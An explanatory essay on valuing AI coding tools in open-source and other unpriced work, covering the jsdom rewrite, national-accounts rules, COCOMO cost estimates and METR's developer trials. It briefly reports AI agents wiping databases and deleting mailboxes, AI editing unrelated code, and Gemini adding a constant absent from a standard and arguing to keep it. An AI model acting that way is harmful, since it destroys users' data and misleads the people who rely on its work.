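# Measuring the value of AI tools in open source, science and other unpriced work

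## Why output without a price is hard to value

Unpriced output is goods and services that people get without paying, so no sale records their value. The standard example is open-source software, whose source code anyone may use, study, change and share under a public licence. Free scientific databases, openly published papers and answers on public forums are other examples. Many people now make such things with AI tools, and economists and software researchers have tried several ways to estimate how much the tools contribute. Much of the difficulty predates AI, since economists have no settled way to value things that nobody buys.

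### A bug fix and its paper trail

jsdom is a free library, meaning a package of code that other programmers build into their own software. It imitates part of a web browser and has about 48 million downloads a week. On domenic.me its maintainer (the person who reviews contributions to a project and keeps it working) recounts how he repaired it on winter trips while his friends were out on the slopes. Someone had reported a bug in 2019 that embarrassed him, because he had got something fundamental wrong. For years he meant to fix it "next weekend", and eventually he admitted to himself that he wouldn't. Then he tried Claude Code, an AI programming tool made by the company Anthropic. Over about three weeks he used it to tear out and rewrite the part of jsdom that loads resources. He closed five hard bug reports, one of them dating from 2016, and along the way he reported several faults to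 the authors of Undici, a separate library. He is retired and did all this in his free time.

Economic statistics capture very little of this unpriced work. If a maintainer pays for an AI subscription, the fee appears in the provider's revenue and in household spending. Anthropic's Claude Max 20x plan, for example, cost $200 a month in February 2026. But even the fee can be missing from the statistics. Willison (2026), in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*, reported that Anthropic was giving the plan away for six months to as many as 10,000 open-source contributors, worth $1,200 each at list price. Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* confirm that the applicant pays nothing. A post from PyPy (2026), a project that maintains an alternative version of the Python programming language, describes a day that one recipient spent on the project's failing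 tests, with no money changing hands for the plan or the work. Most of the failures were minor, such as incorrectly worded error messages.

When a volunteer repairs open source code, nobody records the code or the hours spent on it in an account. The users' gain is harder to trace because a firm that gets better software for free may sell more or earn a larger profit, but statisticians will record that under the firm's name, with nothing to link it to the volunteer.

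No one bills for the time spent reviewing contributions, either. An outsider who wants an open-source project to adopt a change sends a pull request, which someone with authority must review before merging. *An AI-generated pull request that actually makes sense* (Ramblings of Software Craftsman, 2026) is a maintainer's account of one such request, sent to Eve, a free framework for building web services. The contributor openly said that Claude had written both the fix, for a small fault in pagination, and its test. Lacking the database needed to run the tests at home, the contributor marked the request as a draft until the project's automatic checks had passed. The maintainer was pleased, but he adds that people flood open-source projects with auto-generated junk and that some of it has reached his own. Someone has to review the good requests and the junk alike.

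### What a price does

Prices act as weights that let people add unlike things. Suppose a town's bakers sell 100 loaves at $4 each and its barbers give 10 haircuts at $30 each. Adding the quantities gives 110 loaves and haircuts, which isn't a useful total. Multiplying each quantity by its price puts both in dollars, so $400 of bread and $300 of haircuts add up to $700.

Price is a defensible weight for output because it approximates both the value of the last unit to its buyer and the cost of that unit to its maker. The UN Statistics Division's *Guidance Note AI.1 on Valuation principles and methodologies* explains that people keep buying until one more unit is worth to them just what it costs, and that a similar logic holds for producers. The link between prices and welfare depends on competitive markets and on the absence of externalities, which are benefits or costs that fall on people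 who took no part in the decision that caused them.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the best-known total of this kind. It is the value of what a country produces in a year or a quarter, at market prices where they exist. Statisticians subtract the goods and services that producers use up in making other products, so that flour is not counted twice, at the mill and again in the loaf.

Before statisticians can weight outputs, they have to decide what counts as output. The line they draw is called the production boundary. In the international rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA), the first test is whether one person could do the activity for another. The UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), which contains draft chapters for the 2025 edition, gives exercise as an example that fails, because hiring someone to jog for you doesn't make you fitter. Cooking passes, but the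 SNA also excludes most services that households produce for themselves, so a restaurant dinner is inside the boundary and a home-cooked one is outside. Software that unpaid volunteers write is also outside, because the SNA treats writing it as a leisure activity.

The national accounts also leave out labour that people donate to non-profit institutions, according to another draft chapter, the United Nations' *National accounts and measures of wellbeing and sustainability*. The drafters say that leaving such work out is no judgement on its worth. They want totals that help with economic analysis and policy, and they warn against reading GDP as a measure of wellbeing. The economist Simon Kuznets gave much the same warning in 1934, in a line that Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2022) quote at the start of *GDP-B*, their proposal for a broader measure.

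Even when output has a price, the national accounts leave out consumer surplus, the difference between the most a user would pay and what the user does pay. Suppose three people would pay at most $500, $200 and $50 a year for a program, and the seller charges $50. All three buy it, and the accounts show $150 but not the surplus of $450 + $150 + $0, or $600. If the seller then makes the program free, the users' surplus from the same program rises to $750, but its recorded value falls to zero because national accountants enter free goods at a price of zero, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out.

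Zero is the right price for valuing one more use of something free, because people keep using it until another use is worth nothing to them. But it is useless for valuing all the uses together, since 48 million downloads multiplied by zero is zero.

Open-source software is also a public good in the economic sense, because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Everyone who uses jsdom gets the same code, but it matters more to some users than to others, and its total value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. No purchase reveals any of those amounts, whereas buyers of bread all face one price and show how much they want by how many loaves they buy.

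### Substitutes for a price

In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect the full economic impact of generative AI to be hard to measure with current statistical frameworks, and they call for statistics on tasks and outcomes. Researchers already use several substitutes for price to value unpriced work.

| Substitute | Question it answers | For jsdom |
|---|---|---|
| Input cost | What did the makers spend on labour, equipment and bought-in services? | The subscription fee, plus some notional wage for three weeks of spare time |
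| Replacement cost | What would it cost to produce the thing again if it did not exist? | The bill for having programmers write jsdom from scratch |
| Willingness to accept | What is the smallest payment for which users would give it up? | The sum users would demand for doing without jsdom |
| Time saved | How much longer would the same work have taken without AI? | Hours of coding by hand, less hours with Claude Code |
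| Counts of output | How many items did people produce? | Commits, closed bug reports, releases |

Input cost has the longest official history. National accountants use it for government services that have no market price, adding up wages, materials, taxes on production less subsidies, and the depreciation of equipment. A volunteer has no wage, so they would have to estimate one from either the cost of hiring somebody for the job or what the volunteer could have earned doing something else. In its advice on unpaid household work, the UN Statistics Division prefers the hiring cost for figures that have to fit the national accounts. The choice could matter a great deal in the jsdom case. The maintainer used to work on the Chrome browser at Google, so someone with his experience would be expensive to hire, but he is retired and may have given up no earnings.

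AI makes it harder to infer value from cost. Suppose a fix takes 40 hours of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, but only 10 hours and $50 in fees with AI. The input cost drops from $2,400 to $650, so a measure based on cost would show the fix losing nearly three-quarters of its value, even though users receive the same repair. Replacement cost, the estimated cost of rebuilding the software, has the same weakness if the rebuilders are assumed to have AI too. It also ignores use. Rewriting jsdom's roughly one million lines of code would cost about as much as rewriting a million lines of similar difficulty that nobody has ever run.

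Willingness to accept measures what something is worth to its users. Researchers ask people, for example, whether they would go without coffee for a month in exchange for $10, $100 or $200. Someone who gives up coffee also stops paying for it and will allow for that saving in the answer, so the sum they name equals their consumer surplus at the going price, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains. This works for things people know they use, but a library like jsdom sits inside other software, and most of the people who benefit from it have probably never heard of it. Willingness to accept measures welfare, whereas GDP adds up what people exchange, and the United Nations draft warns that nobody can validly add the two together.

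Measuring time saved means comparing how long a job took with how long it would have taken without the AI tool. The best way to do this is a randomized trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get the tool, so that the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. Outside a trial, researchers mostly depend on people's own estimates of how long a job would have taken by hand. These estimates can mislead, as the jsdom rewrite shows. The maintainer had already decided to leave the 2019 bug alone, so an estimate of the hours saved would count hours he was never going to work.

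Counts are easy to collect and easy to distort, sometimes unintentionally. One developer's first pass at a rewrite took five days and 43 commits, which he squashed into a single commit before starting a second round of 77. The same five days of work count as 43 commits before the squash and one after it.

### Faster, more valuable, and for whom

People tend to conflate three questions about AI and productivity: whether AI makes a worker faster, whether it makes the worker's total output more valuable, and who gains or loses. The answers can differ within a single project.

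jsdom's maintainer thinks that the AI agents of early 2026 probably do speed up experienced programmers on large codebases, but he is much less sure about the value of the resulting work. The bug from 2016 had received only six upvotes while it was open. He suspects that most of jsdom's users would be better served by a lighter tool or by a real browser controlled by a program. The rewrite also drew him away from a Japanese flashcard project whose next steps, user testing and design, were less fun. He imagines a disciplined team that uses AI to ship in half the time, and a less disciplined one that ships on the old schedule but also fixes every trivial bug and builds several side projects. The second team would score very well on time saved or number of commits.

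The jsdom maintainer may be too hard on his own library. Upvotes come only from people who go looking for the bug report, and 48 million weekly downloads suggest that some people find jsdom useful. Neither number shows how much the fix was worth. For the same reason, researchers who speak of AI's "uplift" have to say whether they mean speed on the old tasks, speed on the new ones or the total value of the work.

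The benefits and burdens of unpriced work can fall on different people. jsdom's maintainer found the project fun again, which matters in a hobby, and its users got a better library for free. Undici's developers got useful bug reports but also more work. The PyPy contributor, worried by stories about AI agents wiping databases and deleting mailboxes, first had to build a sealed-off environment for the tool, and did that extra work alone. Junk pull requests are an externality, because the maintainer loses time to a decision the sender made.

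Draft chapters from the UK Statistics Authority state that the System of National Accounts (SNA) puts no value on externalities. An article from Brookings lists other harms from AI that national accounts undercount, including cyber risk and loss of privacy. Even a perfect total would not show who bears the losses, since users could gain many times what maintainers lose without any money or time going back to the maintainers.

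### Unpriced work that someone pays for

Much open-source work is done by people paid to do it, though some contributors are retired volunteers. Korkmaz, Santiago Calderón and colleagues, in *From GitHub to GDP*, give the example of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's cloud computing. Linus Torvalds started it for fun, and employees of more than 400 companies have contributed to it since 2009. Guido van Rossum started Python as a Christmas hobby project while on the staff of a national research institute, and Microsoft hired him out of retirement decades later. The database PostgreSQL grew out of a federally funded project at the University of California, Berkeley. Schrape (2017) argues that large technology firms have gained considerable influence over leading projects, and that volunteers working for pleasure do not run the established ones.

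Free-to-use output and unpaid work leave different gaps in the record. When a company's programmer writes open-source code, statisticians can count the programmer's salary but nothing about the code's users. For unpaid work, Korkmaz and colleagues report that the US national accounts do not measure households' investment in software.

Most scientists draw a salary from a university, institute or firm, and often give their papers and data away. When the employer is a government or non-profit body, accountants generally value the work at what it cost. If a biologist at a public university uses AI to write four papers a year instead of two, or to write the same two in less time, her measured output stays the same as long as her salary does.

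## What open-source software costs to write and to replace

How the national accounts treat open-source software depends on who wrote it and why. Under *Digitalisation*, the United Nations' draft chapter for the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), open-source code written by the staff of a company, university, government body or non-profit institution counts as investment, and statisticians value it by its costs, mainly the programmers' pay. Independent developers who write open-source code commercially count as small unincorporated businesses, and their work is investment too. The draft leaves unpaid volunteers' work outside the production boundary (paragraph 22.74). The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted the new SNA in March 2025, and the IMF (2025) recommends that countries implement it in 2029–2030.

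The exclusion of volunteers doesn't obviously follow from the SNA's own principles. CISSTAT's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, a summary from the statistical committee of the Commonwealth of Independent States, opens with the general rule that goods and services made for somebody other than the producer are inside the boundary. Software that households write for their own use is outside by convention. Publishing a library for strangers looks much more like producing for others than producing for one's own use, but the SNA's drafters exclude this work anyway.

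Suppose two programmers each spend 100 hours writing identical libraries, one for an employer at $60 an hour and the other as a volunteer. Korkmaz and colleagues report that US statisticians multiply programmers' pay by about 2.07 to cover pensions, equipment, energy and other costs. The statisticians would therefore value the employee's library at about $12,400 and the volunteer's at zero.

Statisticians also value free software by its cost when the price of a similar product would be a better guide to its usefulness. If a public university gives away a program and a company sells a similar one for $500, they still value the free program at what the university spent on it. The United Nations draft explicitly rules out using the company's price. As a result, when a firm replaces a commercial database with a free one from a university, measured investment in software falls, even though the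 firm still has a database and has saved money.

### From lines of code to dollars

To estimate the cost of software that organisations write for themselves, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis counts people in occupations such as programmer and web developer, assumes that they spend some share of their time making software, and multiplies by wages and a mark-up for other costs. This method misses people such as biostatisticians and earth scientists who write code as a sideline. Korkmaz and colleagues instead start from the code and work back to the people who must have written it.

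They collected data from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. They looked for every public repository (a project's files and their history of changes) with an open-source licence that a computer could recognise, leaving out copies and archived projects. This gave them 7.6 million repositories and 3.2 million contributors. For each repository, they added up the lines of code contributed each year from 2009 to 2019.

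To turn lines into labour they used the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which the software engineer Barry Boehm developed to predict the cost of commercial projects. Its basic equation is:

> Effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

A person-month is one person working full time for a month. By this formula, 10,000 lines take about 27 person-months and 30,000 lines take about 85. The exponent is slightly above 1 because bigger projects need more coordination, so each line takes slightly more work. The values 2.4 and 1.05 are for "organic" software, Boehm's term for software that a small, experienced team writes to solve a familiar kind of problem.

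COCOMO has another equation for how long the project will last:

> Development time in months = 2.5 × (effort)^0.38

The 10,000-line project would last about 8.7 months, which implies a team of three.

Someone following the textbook would now multiply the 27 person-months by a monthly labour cost. Korkmaz and colleagues do something else. They take the development time and multiply it by their own estimate of team size, which is the number of lines added in the year divided by 65,000. The formula in their appendix is:

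> Cost in person-months = 2.5 × (2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05)^0.38 × (thousands of lines ÷ 65)

For a project that adds 65,000 lines in a year, the textbook equation gives 192 person-months, or roughly ten people for eighteen months, while the adapted formula gives one person for eighteen months. Using the textbook equation would have made the estimated cost of projects that size about ten times as high.

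The figure of 65,000 lines is meant to be the most that one contributor typically writes in a month, and it comes from the 88th percentile of contributors' monthly averages. COCOMO assumes 132 productive hours a month, so this is about 490 lines an hour, or eight a minute, which is faster than anyone programs by hand. AI coding assistants are unlikely to explain it, because the data end before they were in general use. More likely, many of the lines come from data files or automatically generated documentation, which the researchers acknowledge are in some repositories and inflate the estimate.

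They tested how far their results depend on the type of software. Giving every project the parameters for "embedded" software, the most demanding type in COCOMO, changed the annual totals by less than 4%. They attribute this to the many small teams on GitHub and to the few projects that account for most of the code, but the formula is also part of the reason. Under the textbook equation, reclassifying a 10,000-line project from organic to embedded raises its effort from 27 to 57 person-months, but its development time only from 8.7 to 9.1 months. The adapted formula uses development time, so its results change little. The test doesn't cover the more important choice between the two equations.

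The last step is to multiply person-months by a monthly cost, which is programmers' wages plus the mark-up that official statisticians use. This puts US investment in open-source software in 2019 at $37.8 billion, the work of about 185,000 full-time contributors at roughly $17,000 per person-month. After depreciation, the stock of open-source software that Americans had built up was worth $74.3 billion.

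For comparison, private investment in software of all kinds was $448 billion in the same year, according to official figures. It would be wrong to add the full $37.8 billion to that total, or to GDP, because salaried workers write much of the code. The accounts should already include their work, though not separately as open source, so only the unpaid work would add to either figure.

### Who wrote it

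The data show the unpaid part least clearly. Korkmaz and colleagues assigned contributors to sectors by comparing the biography, employer and email address in each GitHub profile with lists of universities, government bodies and other organisations. Many profiles contain little information, and the researchers could place only about 382,000 of the 3.19 million contributors worldwide (12%) in any sector. The US investment for 2019 divides as follows.

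| Sector | Investment, millions of dollars | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 10,258 | 27% |
| Business | 6,406 | 17% |
| Government | 445 | 1% |
| Households | 189 | 0.5% |
| Non-profit institutions | 134 | 0.4% |
| Not assigned | 20,329 | 54% |

Universities' large lead over business is surprising, given how many companies pay people to work on open-source projects. The method may partly explain this, because university email addresses are easy to recognise and academic repositories may hold more data files that the formula counts as code.

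People are assigned to sectors based on their profiles, regardless of who paid for the work, so the $189 million for households doesn't measure what American volunteers contribute. A programmer who names an employer and writes free software on Sundays will usually be counted under business, and a retired volunteer with a blank profile and a Gmail address is in the unassigned 54%. Unpaid work could therefore account for a small or large share of the $37.8 billion.

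The total could be too high or too low. It includes data files, which push it up. But about two-thirds of the recorded changes came from people whose country the researchers couldn't identify, so some American work is missing. Some famous projects, including the programming languages Python and Julia, are also missing because their repositories have licence texts in a non-standard form, which GitHub's software didn't recognise as open source. The researchers consider their estimate a lower bound, but that would be easier to accept if they had measured how much of the counted material was code.

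### Writing it once, or once per firm

In *The Value of Open Source Software*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) also estimate the cost of rewriting code from its length and programmers' wages, but they combine this with data on which open-source packages firms use and how many firms use each one. Rewriting the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If open source did not exist and every firm had to write its own version of each package it uses, firms would spend $8.8 trillion.

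The second figure is about 2,100 times the first, almost entirely because it counts the cost of writing the software once for each user. For example, a library of 10,000 lines that takes 27 person-months at $17,000 a month costs about $460,000 to write. If 2,000 firms use it and each had to write the same code itself, the total would be $920 million.

The $4.15 billion needed to replace the world's widely used open-source software is far less than the $37.8 billion that Americans alone invested in open source in a single year, mainly because the two figures cover different software. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou count packages that firms rely on, while Korkmaz and colleagues count anything on GitHub with a recognised licence, including student exercises and abandoned experiments that only the author ever ran. Differences in wages and in the cost formula also contribute to the gap. Among the packages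 that firms use, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou attribute 96% of the $8.8 trillion in value to the work of 5% of the developers, a concentration that a count of lines would not show.

People often quote the $8.8 trillion as what open source is worth, but it is not consumer surplus. Suppose three firms use the $460,000 library. It brings in $20,000 for one of them, $300,000 for another and $5 million for the third. The most each would pay depends on its benefit and on its alternatives:

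- The firm that gains $20,000 would pay up to $20,000, and would otherwise do without.
- The firm that gains $300,000 would pay up to $300,000. It wouldn't spend $460,000 on a rewrite either.
- The firm that gains $5 million would pay up to $460,000, because above that price it would write its own.

Since the library is free, the surplus is the full amount the three firms would pay for it, or $780,000. Writing the library once costs $460,000, and having each firm write it costs $1.38 million. Neither cost measures the surplus, because the first would be the same if the firms gained nothing from the library, and the second includes two rewrites that no sensible firm would pay for.

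In practice the surplus would probably be lower still, because firms could share the cost of writing one version, or buy the library from a company that wrote it to sell. If a commercial version cost $50,000, the three firms would pay at most $20,000, $50,000 and $50,000 for the free one, or $120,000 in total. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou calculate that without open source, firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. That figure is a good indication of how much code firms share, but it isn't a forecast of what they would spend, because if thousands of firms were each paying to write the same library, somebody would soon start selling it.

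The $8.8 trillion is therefore best read as an upper limit on what these firms would pay for these packages, since they could write their own instead. It leaves out the value to people who use open-source software at home and any benefit that firms pass on to their customers.

### What AI does to an estimate based on cost

The formulas behind these estimates assume a fairly stable relation between a program's length, the labour that went into it and its usefulness. That relation was always loose, and AI weakens it further.

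Imagine that a programmer could write a library by hand in 10,000 lines and 27 person-months, just as COCOMO predicts. With AI the programmer produces a library that does exactly the same things, but the code is wordier and runs to 30,000 lines. The work takes a third of the time. At $17,000 a month, and ignoring the fee for the AI, the estimates are:

| Basis of the estimate | By hand | With AI |
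|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, textbook COCOMO | 27 person-months, $460,000 | 85 person-months, $1.45 million |
| Hours worked | 27 person-months, $460,000 | 9 person-months, $150,000 |
| What the library does | The same | The same |

The library's value has slightly more than tripled if measured by lines of code, but fallen by two-thirds if measured by hours. The two methods gave the same value before AI and now give values more than nine times apart, although users have noticed no difference. AI may well make some code shorter too, or a careful programmer may trim what the tool produces, and then the line count would understate the value instead.

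Korkmaz and colleagues' adapted formula exaggerates the effect of extra code because it uses the number of lines twice, to estimate both development time and team size. If a project adds 195,000 lines in a year instead of 65,000, three times as much code, its estimated effort rises nearly fivefold, from 18 to 86 person-months.

Writing the same code faster also raises the estimate, because the researchers apply the formula separately to each year. Spread evenly over three years, 195,000 lines are estimated at 55 person-months, but the same lines written in one year are estimated at 86. A team that used AI to finish three years of work in one would appear to have put in more labour, when it had put in less.

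Rewrites cause a related problem because the method counts added lines. If programmers replace 10,000 lines with 10,000 better ones, the formula treats the new lines as new investment. Some of them are, since repairs and improvements have value. But a rewrite used to take enough work that people needed a reason to do it. When an AI tool can do most of the typing, a project can add many lines while its users see very little change. Counts of commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history, have a similar weakness.

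Official statisticians have the opposite problem, because they start from the payroll and so miss any extra software that AI helps the same staff produce. In principle, a price index could correct this by showing that each unit of software had become cheaper. But the index for software that organisations write for themselves is based on the cost of inputs such as programmers' pay, so it largely misses gains in output per hour. Korkmaz and colleagues say their own method has this fault, and they mention ChatGPT and GitHub's Copilot as tools that might disrupt the cost model.

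If AI cut the cost of rewriting software by nine-tenths, the every-firm figure would shrink from $8.8 trillion to $880 billion. Part of that fall would be a real drop in what open-source software saves firms. In the example of the three firms, a rewrite would cost $46,000 instead of $460,000, and no firm would pay more than that for the free library. The most they would pay in total would drop from $780,000 to $112,000. The library would save them less because rewriting it had become cheaper, so they would be no worse off.

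### Mending the formula

One repair is to recalibrate COCOMO. The original reflected programming practice around 1980, and its successor, COCOMO II, was based on 163 projects and meant for the 1990s. Korkmaz and colleagues suggest that the records now available could support a much larger sample, and that a better model could distinguish between programming languages and between complex functions and routine commands. New coefficients would better estimate the labour that today's code requires, but they would make estimates from different years impossible to compare and would go out of date quickly if the tools kept changing.

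Another possibility is to count function points instead of lines. Software engineers have long had cost models based on function points, which measure a program by what it does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts, the reports it produces and the files it maintains. The library in the table above would have the same number of function points at 10,000 lines as at 30,000, so wordy code would no longer inflate its value. Function points are harder to count than lines, though, especially across millions of repositories. Converting them to dollars also still requires an estimate of how many hours each one takes, and AI changes that number.

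Researchers could avoid that problem by keeping the hours per function point fixed at their level before AI. Economists do something similar when they measure growth in bread output by valuing every year's loaves at one year's prices. If programmers used AI to write twice as many useful functions, the estimate would double, regardless of their hours or line counts. It would also double if nobody wanted the new functions.

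The accounts would be more likely to reflect cheaper production if they used a price index for packaged software, which tracks what buyers pay, provided that competition makes sellers pass the savings on. Korkmaz and colleagues adjust for inflation with the input-based index, but they also try the packaged-software index, reasoning that people use open-source programs much as they use software from a shop. The switch adds about 2.4 percentage points a year to the growth of real investment between 2009 and 2019.

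In its draft of the new SNA, the United Nations asks countries to treat AI systems as a special type of software and encourages them to publish investment in those systems separately. This should make it easier to see how much organisations spend on building and buying AI, but it doesn't cover the code that people write with AI.

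## METR's randomized trials with open-source developers

The cost formulas estimate labour from the code it produced. Researchers can instead time programmers at work and randomly assign which tasks they can use AI for. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran two such trials with open-source developers in 2025. In the first, developers took longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had saved them time. In the second, they probably took less time, but METR considers the result unreliable because so many developers were by then avoiding work without AI.

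Newer tools have since surpassed those used in both trials. Developers in the first mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so its result is not an estimate of how AI affects programmers at the end of 2026. The evidence on how such measurements go wrong is less outdated.

### Earlier trials

Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a very basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took 56% less time. In METR's paper on its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that most software work is nothing like this and that the AI's training data probably included many similar servers. Paradis and colleagues tested something closer to normal work. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*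 (2026) reports that they gave 96 Google engineers a complex task of the sort found in large companies, and that AI cut the time by about 21%.

Cui and colleagues studied developers doing their usual jobs. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), their three field experiments covered 4,867 developers at companies including Microsoft and Accenture, and those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The experiments measured completed tasks mainly by counting pull requests, and that count rises if people split a large request into smaller ones. Gambacorta and colleagues counted lines of code, which increase when code is wordier.

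All these trials tested tools that complete code or answer questions in a chat, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out. Agents, which can search a project, edit its files and run its tests without step-by-step instructions, came into wide use later.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR wanted real tasks and a measure that AI couldn't inflate. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 commits. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do work they already wanted to do, in these steps:

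1. Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and similar jobs, ideally of two hours or less, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
2. METR flipped a simulated coin for every task. Heads or tails decided whether the developer could use any AI tools they liked, including none, or had to work without generative AI.
3. The developers did the tasks in whatever order they preferred, usually recording their screens. They sent each result to their project as a pull request and reported how many minutes they had actively worked on it, before and after review.

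Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't change the number of tasks, only the time they took. METR expresses the result as:

> Change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A plus sign means tasks took longer with AI, and a minus sign means they took less time. The percentage change in time differs from the percentage change in speed. At −24%, a developer finishes 32% more tasks an hour, and at +19%, a developer finishes about 16% fewer.

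Chance gave slightly harder tasks to the AI side. By the developers' own forecasts, those tasks would have taken 116 minutes by hand on average, against 106 for the others. Partly for this reason, the raw averages differed by +34%. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted an equation that compares tasks with the same forecast:

> log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the change in time is e^β − 1. METR estimated β at about 0.17, which means developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39% (METR, 2026), so the trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but its estimate of how much is imprecise.

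| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that takes two hours by hand would take 96 minutes with AI according to what the developers believed afterwards, but 143 minutes according to the measured effect.

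The developers were fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the most from it. But they thought AI would speed them up overall when it slowed them down, and doing the work barely changed their minds. Only 16 people took part, and the estimate afterwards was a single overall impression, which is harder to get right than the length of one task. Even so, an error this large is a serious problem for anyone who measures AI's benefits by asking programmers how much time it saves them.

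### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and couldn't settle the other nine.

Developers' familiarity with their projects is perhaps the most convincing of the five explanations for the slowdown. AI slowed developers down more on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced, and their notes fit this pattern. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a project's code changes) for the first time, estimated that he would have needed three more hours without AI. People who know a project well need less of this help, and they also know things that nobody has written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, but the model had no access to that information. Developers also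 reported that AI did worse in large, complex projects, where it sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code.

The AI tools were also unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes generated by Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used, and all reported having to modify AI-written code. In the screen recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

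The fifth explanation is over-optimism about AI. METR let the developers work without AI whenever they liked, so anyone who could tell that it was wasting time could have stopped using it. Some may have noticed the lost time and not minded. A few said that working with AI took less effort, though others disagreed, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Making work easier for volunteers has some value even when the work takes longer, but measuring only time leaves that out.

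Several doubts about the trial turned out to matter little. Developers broke the rules in only 3 of the 54 recordings of no-AI tasks that the researchers checked. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the times developers reported. Lack of practice is harder to rule out as an explanation for the slowdown. Developers didn't improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor, but the one developer with more experience than that did work faster with AI.

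The developers may also have done more work on the AI tasks. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on them, but chance could easily produce that difference, and wordier code might explain it. If extra work caused the slowdown, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks should have been slowed down more than the others, but they were slowed down less. With only 246 tasks, splitting the data leaves small groups, and the researchers treat all these comparisons as suggestive. They also say their result doesn't show that AI slowed down most programmers, and that people starting small projects or working in unfamiliar code could have gained a lot.

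### The jsdom maintainer's nineteen tasks

Domenic, the maintainer of jsdom, was one of the sixteen developers. On weekends in March and April 2025, he spent a little over 31 hours on 19 tasks, nine with AI allowed and ten without.

The AI repeatedly wrote code that didn't fit the existing codebase. When he used it to write large numbers of tests, it didn't follow conventions that were obvious from the neighbouring files, and he had to keep checking its work and refining his instructions. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again. It was also surprisingly bad at turning web standards into code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added a constant that isn't in the standard, set it to 16 and gave polite arguments for keeping it.

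Two of his AI tasks each took more than four hours, though he had expected one to take 30 minutes and the other, a batch of tests, to take an hour. He wondered whether METR's random assignment had happened to put his slower tasks in the AI group. But he had both overestimated and underestimated how long tasks would take, with and without AI, and he decided that the average over all the developers was a better guide than his memory of a few slow tasks.

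In retrospect, he wasn't surprised that AI had slowed him down while seeming to speed him up. Getting an agent to do repetitive work felt like a game, and was more fun than typing similar code over and over. On the tasks without AI, he started the recording and worked without distraction on code he knew well. He thought the best hope for saving time was to run several agents at once and review their work in turn, but the trial had him doing one task at a time.

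He also reports that he had been spending most of his time on jsdom reviewing other people's pull requests, and that the trial gave him a reason to tackle his own backlog. METR timed tasks that developers had agreed to complete for pay. AI may help volunteers more by getting them to start a task at all, and a trial of this kind would miss that effect.

### The second trial

METR started another trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results from 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

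| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero. People soon began to cite the −18%, which covers ten developers, as proof that AI makes programmers 18% more productive. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not claimed this. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, puts the change for all the developers together at −6%.

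The difference between the two groups is also hard to reconcile with the explanations from the first trial. If AI helps least in big, old projects, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, but their estimated gain was smaller. This may be chance, since the intervals overlap so much, or the two groups may have kept different kinds of tasks out of the trial.

### Why METR distrusts the result

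Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Those developers probably expected the most from it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

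Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, seven take 57 minutes each and three take 15.

| | By hand | With AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary tasks | 420 minutes | 399 minutes | −5% |
| Three tasks that suit AI | 180 minutes | 45 minutes | −75% |
| All ten | 600 minutes | 444 minutes | −26% |

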